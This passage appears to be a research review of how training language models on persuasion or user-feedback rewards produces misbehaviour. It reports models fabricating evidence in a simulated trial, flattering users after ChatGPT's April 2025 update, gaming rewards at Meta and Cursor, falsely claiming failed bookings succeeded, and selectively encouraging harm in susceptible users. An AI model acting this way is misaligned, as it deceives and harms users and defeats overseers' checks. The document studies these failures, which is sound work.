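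The juror had in effect listed the evidence that would change its mind, and the model supplied it. This may be why the model fabricated more after training with the stubborn juror. Nearly all of those games contained false information, compared with 73% after training with the neutral juror.

The simulated listeners that Liu and colleagues built become more resistant when someone pressures them or keeps repeating an argument, so coercive language should earn a model less reward. But some of those listeners also demand evidence before they change their minds, and unless they can check that evidence, they could still reward a model for making it up.

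After training, both models also invented substantially more claims in two tasks that Wei and colleagues had not trained them on, and the larger model's count more than doubled. In one task, the model played a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advising a tired patient. The model still had instructions to persuade in both tasks, so the results show that fabrication spread to new subjects, but not whether it also spread to ordinary conversation.

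The counts depend on a judge model, which was the same Qwen model that played the juror. Researchers who reviewed 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of the judge's labels. However, they saw those labels before giving their own, and none of the transcripts came from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. The main result probably still holds, because the judge was instructed to leave out doubtful cases and mislabelling is unlikely to explain a rise from one fabrication to six.

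### Which tactics moved the juror?

To see which tactics the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, some with prompts that told the model which tactics to use. For each of the 42 tactics, they calculated the correlation between its use and the juror's final belief. Some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments, so they first subtracted the average effects of each case and each set-up.

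Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations, and training increased all three. Logical appeal and anchoring, both on the "aligned" list, also did well. The reward gave the model no reason to avoid dishonest methods, though it did not single them out.

These are correlations, so they do not show how much each tactic changed the juror's mind. After the juror's belief climbs to 0.9, a model with access to that score may write that guilt is now 90% certain. Belief coercion would then correlate with success without causing it. Researchers could test for causation by adding or removing one sentence in otherwise identical arguments.

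### Lies or mistakes?

When a model invents a confession or makes another claim that the evidence doesn't support, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model recognises the lack of support, and hallucination if it doesn't.

To tell them apart, the team collected invented claims from each model before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were facts about the case. Some prompts gave the model only the case and the evidence. Others put it back in the trial just before the turn where the claim had appeared, and had the judge interrupt to demand a truthful answer.

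Training made the model's fabrications easier to recognise as false, but it also made the model worse at recognising any given set of them. Every version made more mistakes when it was put back in the role of prosecutor.

Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is error rather than deliberate deception. That seems plausible, but the test cannot fully separate the two. A model that has learned to win trials might keep lying when the judge questions it. The test also used only false claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would appear to have lost the ability to spot fabrications. Including real evidence would have revealed this.

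### Which remedies worked?

Wei and colleagues first gave the models definitions of all 42 tactics and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before any reward training, this cut misaligned tactics by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Fine-tuning on arguments in which the judge had found no misaligned tactics helped more. With examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reduction reached 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger.

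The benefit faded once the team began rewarding belief shift, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still behaved somewhat better. In one assault case, the model wrote "No false claims or misrepresentation" in its reasoning and then planned to introduce a letter that did not exist. It dated the letter two days before the assault but described the gap as a week. It also presented the letter as a threat by the defendant, although the quoted words were a warning to him. This looks more like confusion than a careful lie.

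The team then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned tactic the judge found. Each penalty is a third of the largest possible belief shift. The table compares the results with those from training on belief shift alone.

| Training | Misaligned tactics per game (4B / 8B) | Belief shift (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift only, 100 steps | Up by more than 25% | +76% / +132% |
| Rules and penalty, 200 steps | −57% / −55% | +27% / +26% |
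| Rules, GPT-5.4-mini examples and penalty, 200 steps | −72% / −61% | +31% / +49% |

The penalty more than halved the models' misaligned tactics, but it also greatly reduced their gains in persuasiveness. Adding clean examples from GPT-5.4-mini improved both results, probably because the models then had better honest arguments to build on. Examples the models wrote themselves added little. With the full combination, the small models balanced persuasion and honesty about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

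In the case of the sailor's clothes, the model trained with this combination argued from the constable's discovery and the defendants' false denials, and produced no note or video. The juror voted to convict after the second turn, with a belief of 0.82.

Most of the improvement came from a drop in coercive tactics, while false and misleading claims proved harder to remove. The design of the penalty may partly explain this. It applies to false information only once per game, so a model that has invented one fact loses no more reward for inventing others. It also covers only the 11 misaligned tactics, so a model could use more time pressure or appeals to fear without losing any reward.

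The last remedy trained the model to recognise fabrications while it learned to persuade. The model became almost perfect at spotting them when asked, but it used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty reduced misaligned tactics without making the model much better at detecting fabrications. Changing the incentive therefore helped far more than improving detection, regardless of how many fabrications began as honest mistakes.

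### Evidence from real people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, is the largest test with people. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The team also used a language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

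In the second experiment, researchers tried two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune a model on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other was to train a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The chat model then wrote at least 12 drafts of each reply, and the reward model picked one. In a separate test, the researchers simply told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information.

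| Method | Change in persuasion (percentage points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Selecting replies by predicted opinion change | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Instruction to fabricate | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

Selecting for opinion change made the models more persuasive and less accurate, as in the Old Bailey game, but the loss of accuracy was tiny by comparison, at about two points. If 5% of drafts had some feature and the reward model always scored them highest, choosing the best of 12 drafts would put that feature in 46% of replies. The much smaller change in accuracy suggests that the reward model had no strong preference for false claims.

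The instruction to fabricate supports the same conclusion, because it made the model less accurate without making it more persuasive. Persuasion was instead associated with the number of factual claims. Selecting replies by predicted opinion change added about one claim per conversation. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, inaccurate ones had no extra persuasive value. The model may therefore have learned, without being asked, to make more factual claims, with some loss of accuracy as a by-product.

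Accuracy fell more in other comparisons. When the team told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI trained both versions, and outsiders cannot tell which part of the training made the difference.

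Several things could explain why the trial game produced so much more fabrication. Wei and colleagues changed the model's weights over many rounds, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues only chose among drafts from a fixed model. The juror was also told to trust the evidence, while people arguing about British politics already know something about it.

That knowledge may offer less protection than one would hope. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how strongly people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If that holds in general, training on people's changes of opinion would not penalize false claims, just as training on clicks does not, and a model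 would fabricate whenever that was the easiest way to add another claim.

In the same study, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later. A reward recorded at the end of the conversation would therefore give full credit for opinion changes that mostly do not last.

### Does the tendency spread to ordinary conversation?

A model that learns to persuade in a courtroom or a sales chat might also try to persuade users who only want to talk something over. Chang and colleagues tested this in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Each simulated user began by doubting a claim, and the model was not told to argue for it. Fine-tuning on persuasive but harmless arguments more than doubled the model's attempts to promote conspiracy claims.

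The rates changed less on other topics. Attempts to argue for claims such as that human control of AI should be weakened rose from 25% to 33%, and attempts to argue for plainly harmful claims rose from 0% to 4%. If the benchmark's 600 claims are divided equally among its six topics, chance alone could easily produce the first increase and would produce one like the second about 12% of the time. The rate for controversial political claims barely changed (78% to 77%). But the measure counts only arguments for the stated claim, so it would not detect a model that had begun arguing harder against it.

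The team also tried "steering", which adjusts the model's internal activity towards a trait as it writes, without changing its weights. Steering it towards being evil, sycophantic, prone to hallucination or persuasive did not reliably increase its attempts to persuade. Fine-tuning on deliberately evil responses, however, raised attempts to promote plainly harmful claims from 0% to 82%. So the change seems to require training, and the content of the examples matters a great deal.

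This result comes from only one small model and one set of persuasive examples, and no human checked the judge's labels. The test measured attempts to persuade, not whether they would succeed. Running the same test on the models from the Old Bailey game would show whether a reward for changing minds has a similar effect.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* describes an experiment that did use a belief signal, but the models were instructed to be persuasive. The researchers started with a Llama model whose refusals had been mostly removed, and trained it on conspiracy websites to make it fully compliant. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and finally trained it to prefer whichever of two arguments for the same claim had changed readers' minds more. At each stage, the model wrote texts on ten political questions, and 835 Americans read either these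 texts, texts by GPT-4, or neutral texts.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over conspiracy training alone. The final stage, based on changes of mind, added only 0.03. With about 175 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of about 0.24. The argument pairs also came from the same dataset as the earlier fine-tuning, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

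In the American study, GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, even though the model was prompted to persuade and given details about each reader. This is hard to reconcile with the British experiments, in which a single 200-word message from the newer GPT-4o moved opinion by about 7 points. Training the model to copy persuasive examples worked in the American study and training it on data about changed minds did not, while the British experiments found the opposite. The American study was not preregistered and did not count influence tactics, so it cannot show whether any stage of training made the model more manipulative or less accurate.

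## What did deployed chatbots learn from real users' reactions?

Chai Research, Meta and OpenAI have each described using ordinary users' reactions to train a chatbot or pick its replies. Chai predicted whether people would keep talking, Meta counted heart emojis, and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to ChatGPT's training. Meta's chatbot became more cheerful and said goodbye more often, while ChatGPT became more flattering. Only Meta compared models that differed solely in how much weight users' reactions were given, so it has the best evidence about causes.

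### Conversation length and return visits at Chai

Chai's app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used a chatbot with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. It drafted four replies to each message, and a much smaller reward model chose the one the user saw. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, which limited how much its style could change. With four drafts, a habit found in 5% of drafts can appear in at most 19% of the replies users see.

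The team compared three reward models. One predicted whether the conversation would continue, one whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and one whether both would happen. The team tested each model in a chatbot with a separate group of new users for thirty days. The table shows the changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
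|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. The one that predicted retries barely lengthened conversations but increased retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If these are standard errors, the difference in retention between the two models is probably real, but the further gain from combining the two labels could easily be due to chance.

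Users may leave because of bad replies, whether or not the chatbot gives them a reason to stay. Chai's star ratings offer some support for this. A reward model that predicted ratings of at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect.

Irvine and colleagues measured what users did, but not how the replies changed. The replies that the reward models chose could have been better written, more flattering or more likely to end with a question, and any of these could have produced the same figures. The team released the conversations and the models, so other researchers could generate new candidate replies and count the tactics in those each reward model selects.

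The training data was also weighted heavily towards committed users, because each conversation appeared once for every reply in it. On one day in October 2022, half of the app's conversations had ten messages or fewer and 1.2% had more than 500, so the 1.2% contained more messages in total than the shorter half.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can add a heart to a reply, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, to train three chatbots. The chatbots' training differed only in the weight of the heart reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta assigned users to the chatbots at random, and each chatbot answered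 at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,097 (+9.7%) | about 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | Baseline | About half | About half |

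The larger increase in hearts is convincing, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, even though one user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower heart weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. If the published scores are on the helpfulness model's original scale, the 0.25-point gap at the higher weight means that the baseline's reply would win about 56% of comparisons with one from the chatbot trained with that weight. The 0.07-point gap at the lower weight corresponds to about 52%. So the drop at the higher weight was noticeable but not drastic, at least by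 the standards of the annotators whose preferences trained the helpfulness model.

Replies also became more cheerful, according to a sentiment classifier and the team's reading, and used more exclamation marks. For example, when a user expressed thanks, the baseline wished them a wonderful day, while a reply that scored higher for hearts wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Reply length hardly changed. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

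People often add a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The ending probably prompted both the farewell and the heart, but the reward model learned only that the two went together. After training, chatbots said goodbye in conversations that were not ending. One answered a greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". Another, trained with the higher weight on hearts, repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

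Farewells can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points at the higher weight. Even if each of those replies became twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts would rise by only about 2%, compared with the 28% Meta measured. Farewells that don't use the word "bye" would explain some more of the increase, but most of it probably came from the change in tone.

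### Warmth, farewells and missing questions

The cheerful tone is the clearest influence tactic among these changes. It corresponds to Cialdini's principle of liking, and some of it goes beyond politeness. For example, one reply that the reward model scored highly told the user to "know you're loved". Warmth can also comfort people, so a warmer chatbot is not necessarily manipulative. Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so hearts did little to reward accuracy alongside kindness.

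It is less clear that the warmth was unrequested. The team chose hearts partly because they tended to go with encouraging and positive replies, so it had some idea of what it was rewarding. Still, no rule mentioned warmth, and the baseline allows a fair comparison.

Meta treats the farewells as reward hacking, so they were clearly unrequested, but it is doubtful that they are an influence tactic. Saying goodbye to someone who has just said hello does not persuade them of anything, and mostly exploits a correlation between farewells and hearts in the data. A warm farewell might still prompt a heart from a user who feels they should return the gesture. Meta could test this by adding farewells to randomly chosen replies and checking whether hearts increase when the user was not about to leave.

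The missing questions are also a side effect rather than a tactic, but they could matter to users. In one comparison, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline offered to listen and asked what was on their mind. The reply with the higher heart score also offered to listen, but it replaced the question with a reminder that tough times are temporary and a list of resources. That may be less useful to someone who wants to talk.

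Meta's business reason for choosing hearts was also weak. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using Meta AI in their second week. This is a correlation, and 10 points is 100 times the share of replies that get a heart (0.1%). The 28% increase in hearts adds only 0.028 points. Even if hearts caused people to return, that would raise the odds by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues do not report whether users of the heart-trained chatbots came back more often.

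### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI says that an updated version of ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

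According to OpenAI, each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down. OpenAI has not said what that signal was or how much weight it lost.

The formula for the KL penalty shows how two apparently safe changes can have this effect. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's replies are flattering. The main reward scores them 0.5 points lower than other replies, the user-feedback reward scores them 1 point higher, and β is 0.1. (These numbers are invented.)

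| Weight of main reward | Weight of user feedback | Net score of flattery | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.20 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.10 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.05 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 29% |

Either change alone increases flattery from 3% to 8% or 13%, which is still less than in the reference model, but both together push it above the reference model's level. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, which would have shown even the smaller increases.

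Some of OpenAI's human testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. The company chose to rely on good results from its A/B tests over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

### What employees said about version "HH"

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a more detailed account that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers produced many candidates for the update and tested a handful on users. Employees called the winner HH.

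| | OpenAI's published account | Account in the *Times* |
|---|---|---|
| A/B tests | The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily, according to four employees |
| Warnings | Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users |
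| Cause | Several changes may have combined, and user feedback probably amplified the shift | Training gave too much weight to exchanges that users had liked |

The two accounts are consistent, but the *Times* is more definite about the cause than OpenAI's statement. Neither describes a comparison between HH and a copy trained without the thumbs ratings, whereas Meta's three chatbots allowed that kind of comparison for hearts. The claim about users returning daily also rests on employees' recollections, with no published figures.

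If the employees are right, engagement signals served as a reward in HH's training and then as a reason to choose it over the other candidates. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. But HH reportedly did well at bringing users back daily, which is a longer-term signal than a thumbs-up, so a company that measured satisfaction by whether people came back might still have chosen it.

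The rollback may not have removed the problem either. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those included GG. Sycophancy may therefore have built up over several updates, as one would expect if each winner became the starting point for the next round. Comparing HH with GG alone would miss any earlier increase.

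A Wall Street Journal story, excerpted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, reports that OpenAI apparently used more than thumbs ratings. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to the story, prerelease versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but engineers kept using the signals because users liked the model, despite warnings from some staff. Choices between two answers to the same question are cleaner data than scattered thumbs ratings because the topic is the same, but they don't correct for users who prefer the more flattering answer.

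OpenAI has since made ChatGPT less validating, but the company still counts return visits because, its spokesperson told the *Times*, they show that ChatGPT is useful. GPT-5, released in August 2025, pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. Four employees said that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

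GPT-4o kept a small, devoted following. Shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI used feedback about GPT-4o's warmth in later models and let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. Warmth that a user has selected is no longer an unrequested tactic, though flattery that comes with it might be.

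### What companies have disclosed since

Meta published a fuller account of a different product in March 2026. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was to increase engagement, meaning how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

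The team decided not to use reactions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The main signal came from paid annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team used models that predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank possible training examples. Nie and colleagues explain that thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common, and compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy. Users also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model that predicted thumbs-ups scored long answers higher than questions.

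The failure of version 12 was another reason for keeping user reactions out of the direct reward. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but in the live test people used the characters 2.9% less. The share of replies with emojis had also jumped. Training on hearts at Meta AI did produce more hearts, whereas the reward model for version 12 was wrong about what users would respond to. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

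A tactic can also grow even when it is hidden from the reward model. In a smaller experiment, the team removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so that it could not reward them directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Emojis might also have increased because cheerful sentences scored well and the chatbot tends to put emojis in them.

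Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. Too much changed between versions to attribute the rise to any one signal. Nie and colleagues tracked preachiness, refusals and emojis, but did not report how often the characters flattered users or urged them to stay.

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, has also moved away from raw reactions. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* warns that models trained directly on likes, session time or the number of turns tend to pick up extreme patterns such as "clickbait" or become bland. The company instead has a large team of annotators use the app in place of ordinary users, then filters their reactions and discards low-quality examples. It found that session time predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns. Retries were also harder to interpret than Chai assumed,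 because users often retried at emotional high points, such as a confession, to get the perfect version of the scene.

The coding company Cursor turns users' responses to its assistant, Composer, into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made to a user's code. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The team noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

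Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed with real users than on a benchmark, because people with work to do are less willing to accept poor results. That is plausible for programming, where bad code often fails visibly. But a person seeking comfort or praise has no similar way to check a reply, and may be grateful for behaviour that an outside observer would call sycophantic.

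These are only the companies that chose to publish, and none has released before-and-after counts of a full set of influence tactics.

### The same behaviour under different signals

Several of these companies mention how often their models ask questions, so readers can compare how different signals affect this behaviour.

| Product | Signal or rule | Effect on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts | Follow-up questions fell by about half |
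| Meta's characters | Thumbs-up | The model predicting this signal favoured long answers over clarifying questions |
| Composer | Quality of edits | Clarifying questions replaced risky edits |
| Talkie | Evaluation that penalises replies without a "hook" | MiniMax asks for replies that invite an answer |
| Chai | Continued conversation | Not examined |

Training on users' heart reactions made questions rarer, because a question delays the heart that a satisfied user adds. A question also delays a programmer's rejection of an edit, so training on rejections made questions more common. Neither result shows whether users needed the questions.

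Rewarding a chatbot for continued conversation should favour anything that draws another message, including useful questions, cliffhangers and appeals to stay. It would also favour the emotional messages that some companion apps send to users who say goodbye, although that does not show where those messages came from. Chai's retention figures suggest that keeping users in a conversation may not be the best way to bring them back. But Chai never checked whether its continuation model kept users in conversations, so that effect remains a prediction.

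HH's reported eagerness to keep talking suggests that a chatbot can learn from users' reactions to prolong conversations. If ChatGPT's users gave their thumbs-up mainly at the end of conversations, as Meta's did, that signal is an unlikely source of the eagerness. Selecting models by whether users came back daily is a more likely source, as are the head-to-head comparisons. OpenAI could narrow this down by giving HH and the candidates it beat the same conversations and counting how often each one tried to prolong them. If HH did so more often than the other candidates, selection would have played a part. If all the candidates did so more often than GG, the cause would be their shared training.

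## Do models learn to single out susceptible users?

Averages such as those from Meta and OpenAI can hide large differences between users. Training may still reward a tactic that most people dislike if the model uses it only on the few who respond well. In one experiment with simulated users, training on ratings taught a model to single out such users. No published study appears to have shown this in a deployed chatbot, although newer models answer differently when they have information about the user.

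### Why it pays to tell users apart

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations get a positive rating, and that 2% of its users are susceptible, meaning that they reward harmful or misleading responses. A new tactic, such as telling people that whatever they want to do is fine, raises the rate of positive ratings to 60% among susceptible users and lowers it from 10% to 8% among everyone else.

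| Who gets the tactic | Calculation | Positive ratings overall |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 10.0% |
| Everyone | 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 8% | 9.0% |
| Only the susceptible 2% | 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 10% | 11.0% |

Training will discourage the tactic if the model cannot tell users apart, but a model that can will get the highest reward by using the tactic only on susceptible users.

Even weak evidence that a user is susceptible can make the tactic worth using. It gains 50 percentage points with a susceptible user and loses 2 with anyone else, so it produces an average gain whenever the chance that a user is susceptible exceeds 2/52, or about 3.8%. The chance is 2% for a random user, so a clue that doubles it to 4% is enough.

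The formula for the KL penalty implies that a model could learn to use the tactic far more often with susceptible users than with others. Suppose the reference model uses it in 5% of replies, the reward is the chance of a positive rating, and β is 0.1. After training, the tactic appears in 89% of replies to susceptible users and 4% of replies to the rest. Its share of all replies rises only from 5% to 5.8%, so a company that counted it across all conversations would hardly notice the increase.

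### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to target people in this way. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from the user's point of view. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, and the next round used the updated model.

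The team used four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by another model. At first, all the simulated users were susceptible.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or cast doubt on the trip |
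| Advice on risky actions | The user trying something risky, such as gambling, and enjoying it | To play down the risks, which made users more likely to try it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model behaved well in most of these situations, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan "clever" and compared it to a temporary loan.

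Some of these habits carried over to other tasks. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about bookings.

### When only 2% of users were susceptible

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that everyone seeking therapy-like support would reward bad advice, so they repeated the experiment in that setting with a mix of susceptible and other users. They gave the chatbot a short profile of each user, presented as its memory of earlier conversations. The susceptible users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other profiles suggested that the users made their own decisions.

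Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving other users appropriate advice. A version trained with 10% susceptible users advised a restaurant owner recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a "small hit" to get through the week. His profile said that he treated the therapist's words as absolute truth. When the team replaced such traits with a willingness to examine his addiction's effect on his family, the model urged him not to relapse.

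The researchers had decided what the susceptible users would reward, so the encouragement was partly built into the experiment. But they didn't instruct the model to treat people differently or write a reward rule that required it. The model learned to do so because that earned better ratings, so the targeting is a clearer example of an unrequested tactic than the encouragement.

Training on only the best and worst conversations may have helped the model learn from the 2% of users who were susceptible. If the team picked the top sixteenth of conversations from all users together, that 2% could have supplied up to a third of the positive examples. Real ratings can be similarly lopsided, as Meta AI's users give so few hearts that a small group of easily pleased people could account for a large share.

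### A favourite colour was enough

The word "gullible" might have made the susceptible users too easy for the model to identify. In an appendix, Williams and colleagues therefore distinguished the two groups in other ways, this time with half of the users susceptible.

| How susceptible users differed | Result |
|---|---|
| Their profiles showed a liking for red, and the others' for blue | The model learned to target them faster than with the "gullible" profiles |
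| No profile, but their first message made it fairly clear | The model again learned faster |
| No profile, and their first message gave little away | The model struggled with one exchange but had no trouble with two |
| Nothing in the opening; only their later replies could differ | 75% of conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of the others |

The team suggests that describing a user as gullible may make the model more careful at first, which would slow its discovery that harmful replies earn good ratings. The colour test also shows that a model does not need to understand vulnerability to exploit it. The model can use any detail that correlates with generous ratings, and a chatbot's memory of a real user contains many details. However, an arbitrary cue should be much harder to find when only 2% of users share it, and the team did not test this in the appendix.

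Targeting can also affect many people who are not susceptible. If the rates of 75% and 20% held in a population where 2% were susceptible, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with other users. With the ratings from the opening example, positive ratings would still rise from 10% to 10.4%. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on how many users are susceptible, since a model that cannot reliably tell whether someone is susceptible has to go by what works on average.

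### Safety data and judge models

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. Even when these made up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. One likely reason is that general safety examples rarely cover the situations in which harmful replies earned good ratings.

The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove bad conversations before training. The team tried a general instruction to look for harm, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

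In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually have discovered the lie, but a question about the weather sounds like ordinary advice. The judge could see the failed booking and had been told that hiding an error from the user was deceptive, but it still missed many of these conversations.

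In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the problematic conversations, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. A filter removes the worst examples without changing the ratings of the rest. If the most indulgent of the remaining replies still score best, training will keep making the model more indulgent. This may be why the penalty in the Old Bailey experiment, which reduced the reward itself, worked better.

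### What tests and written reasoning showed

Williams and colleagues also ran their trained models through two standard sycophancy tests and a toxicity test. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user hints at an answer, and whether it praises work more when the user says they like it or wrote it. In many cases, the scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users. When only 2% of users had been susceptible, the scores were no different from the original model's.

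These tests contain no profiles resembling those of susceptible users, so they do not trigger the behaviour the model has learned. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not fix the behaviour in the therapy setting. A company that relied on the scores could therefore wrongly conclude that the added data had worked.

The team also asked a trained model to write its reasoning where the user could not see it. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In the restaurant owner's case, it wrote that he needed to keep his job and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back to therapy. Training had not used written reasoning, so nobody had rewarded these justifications directly.

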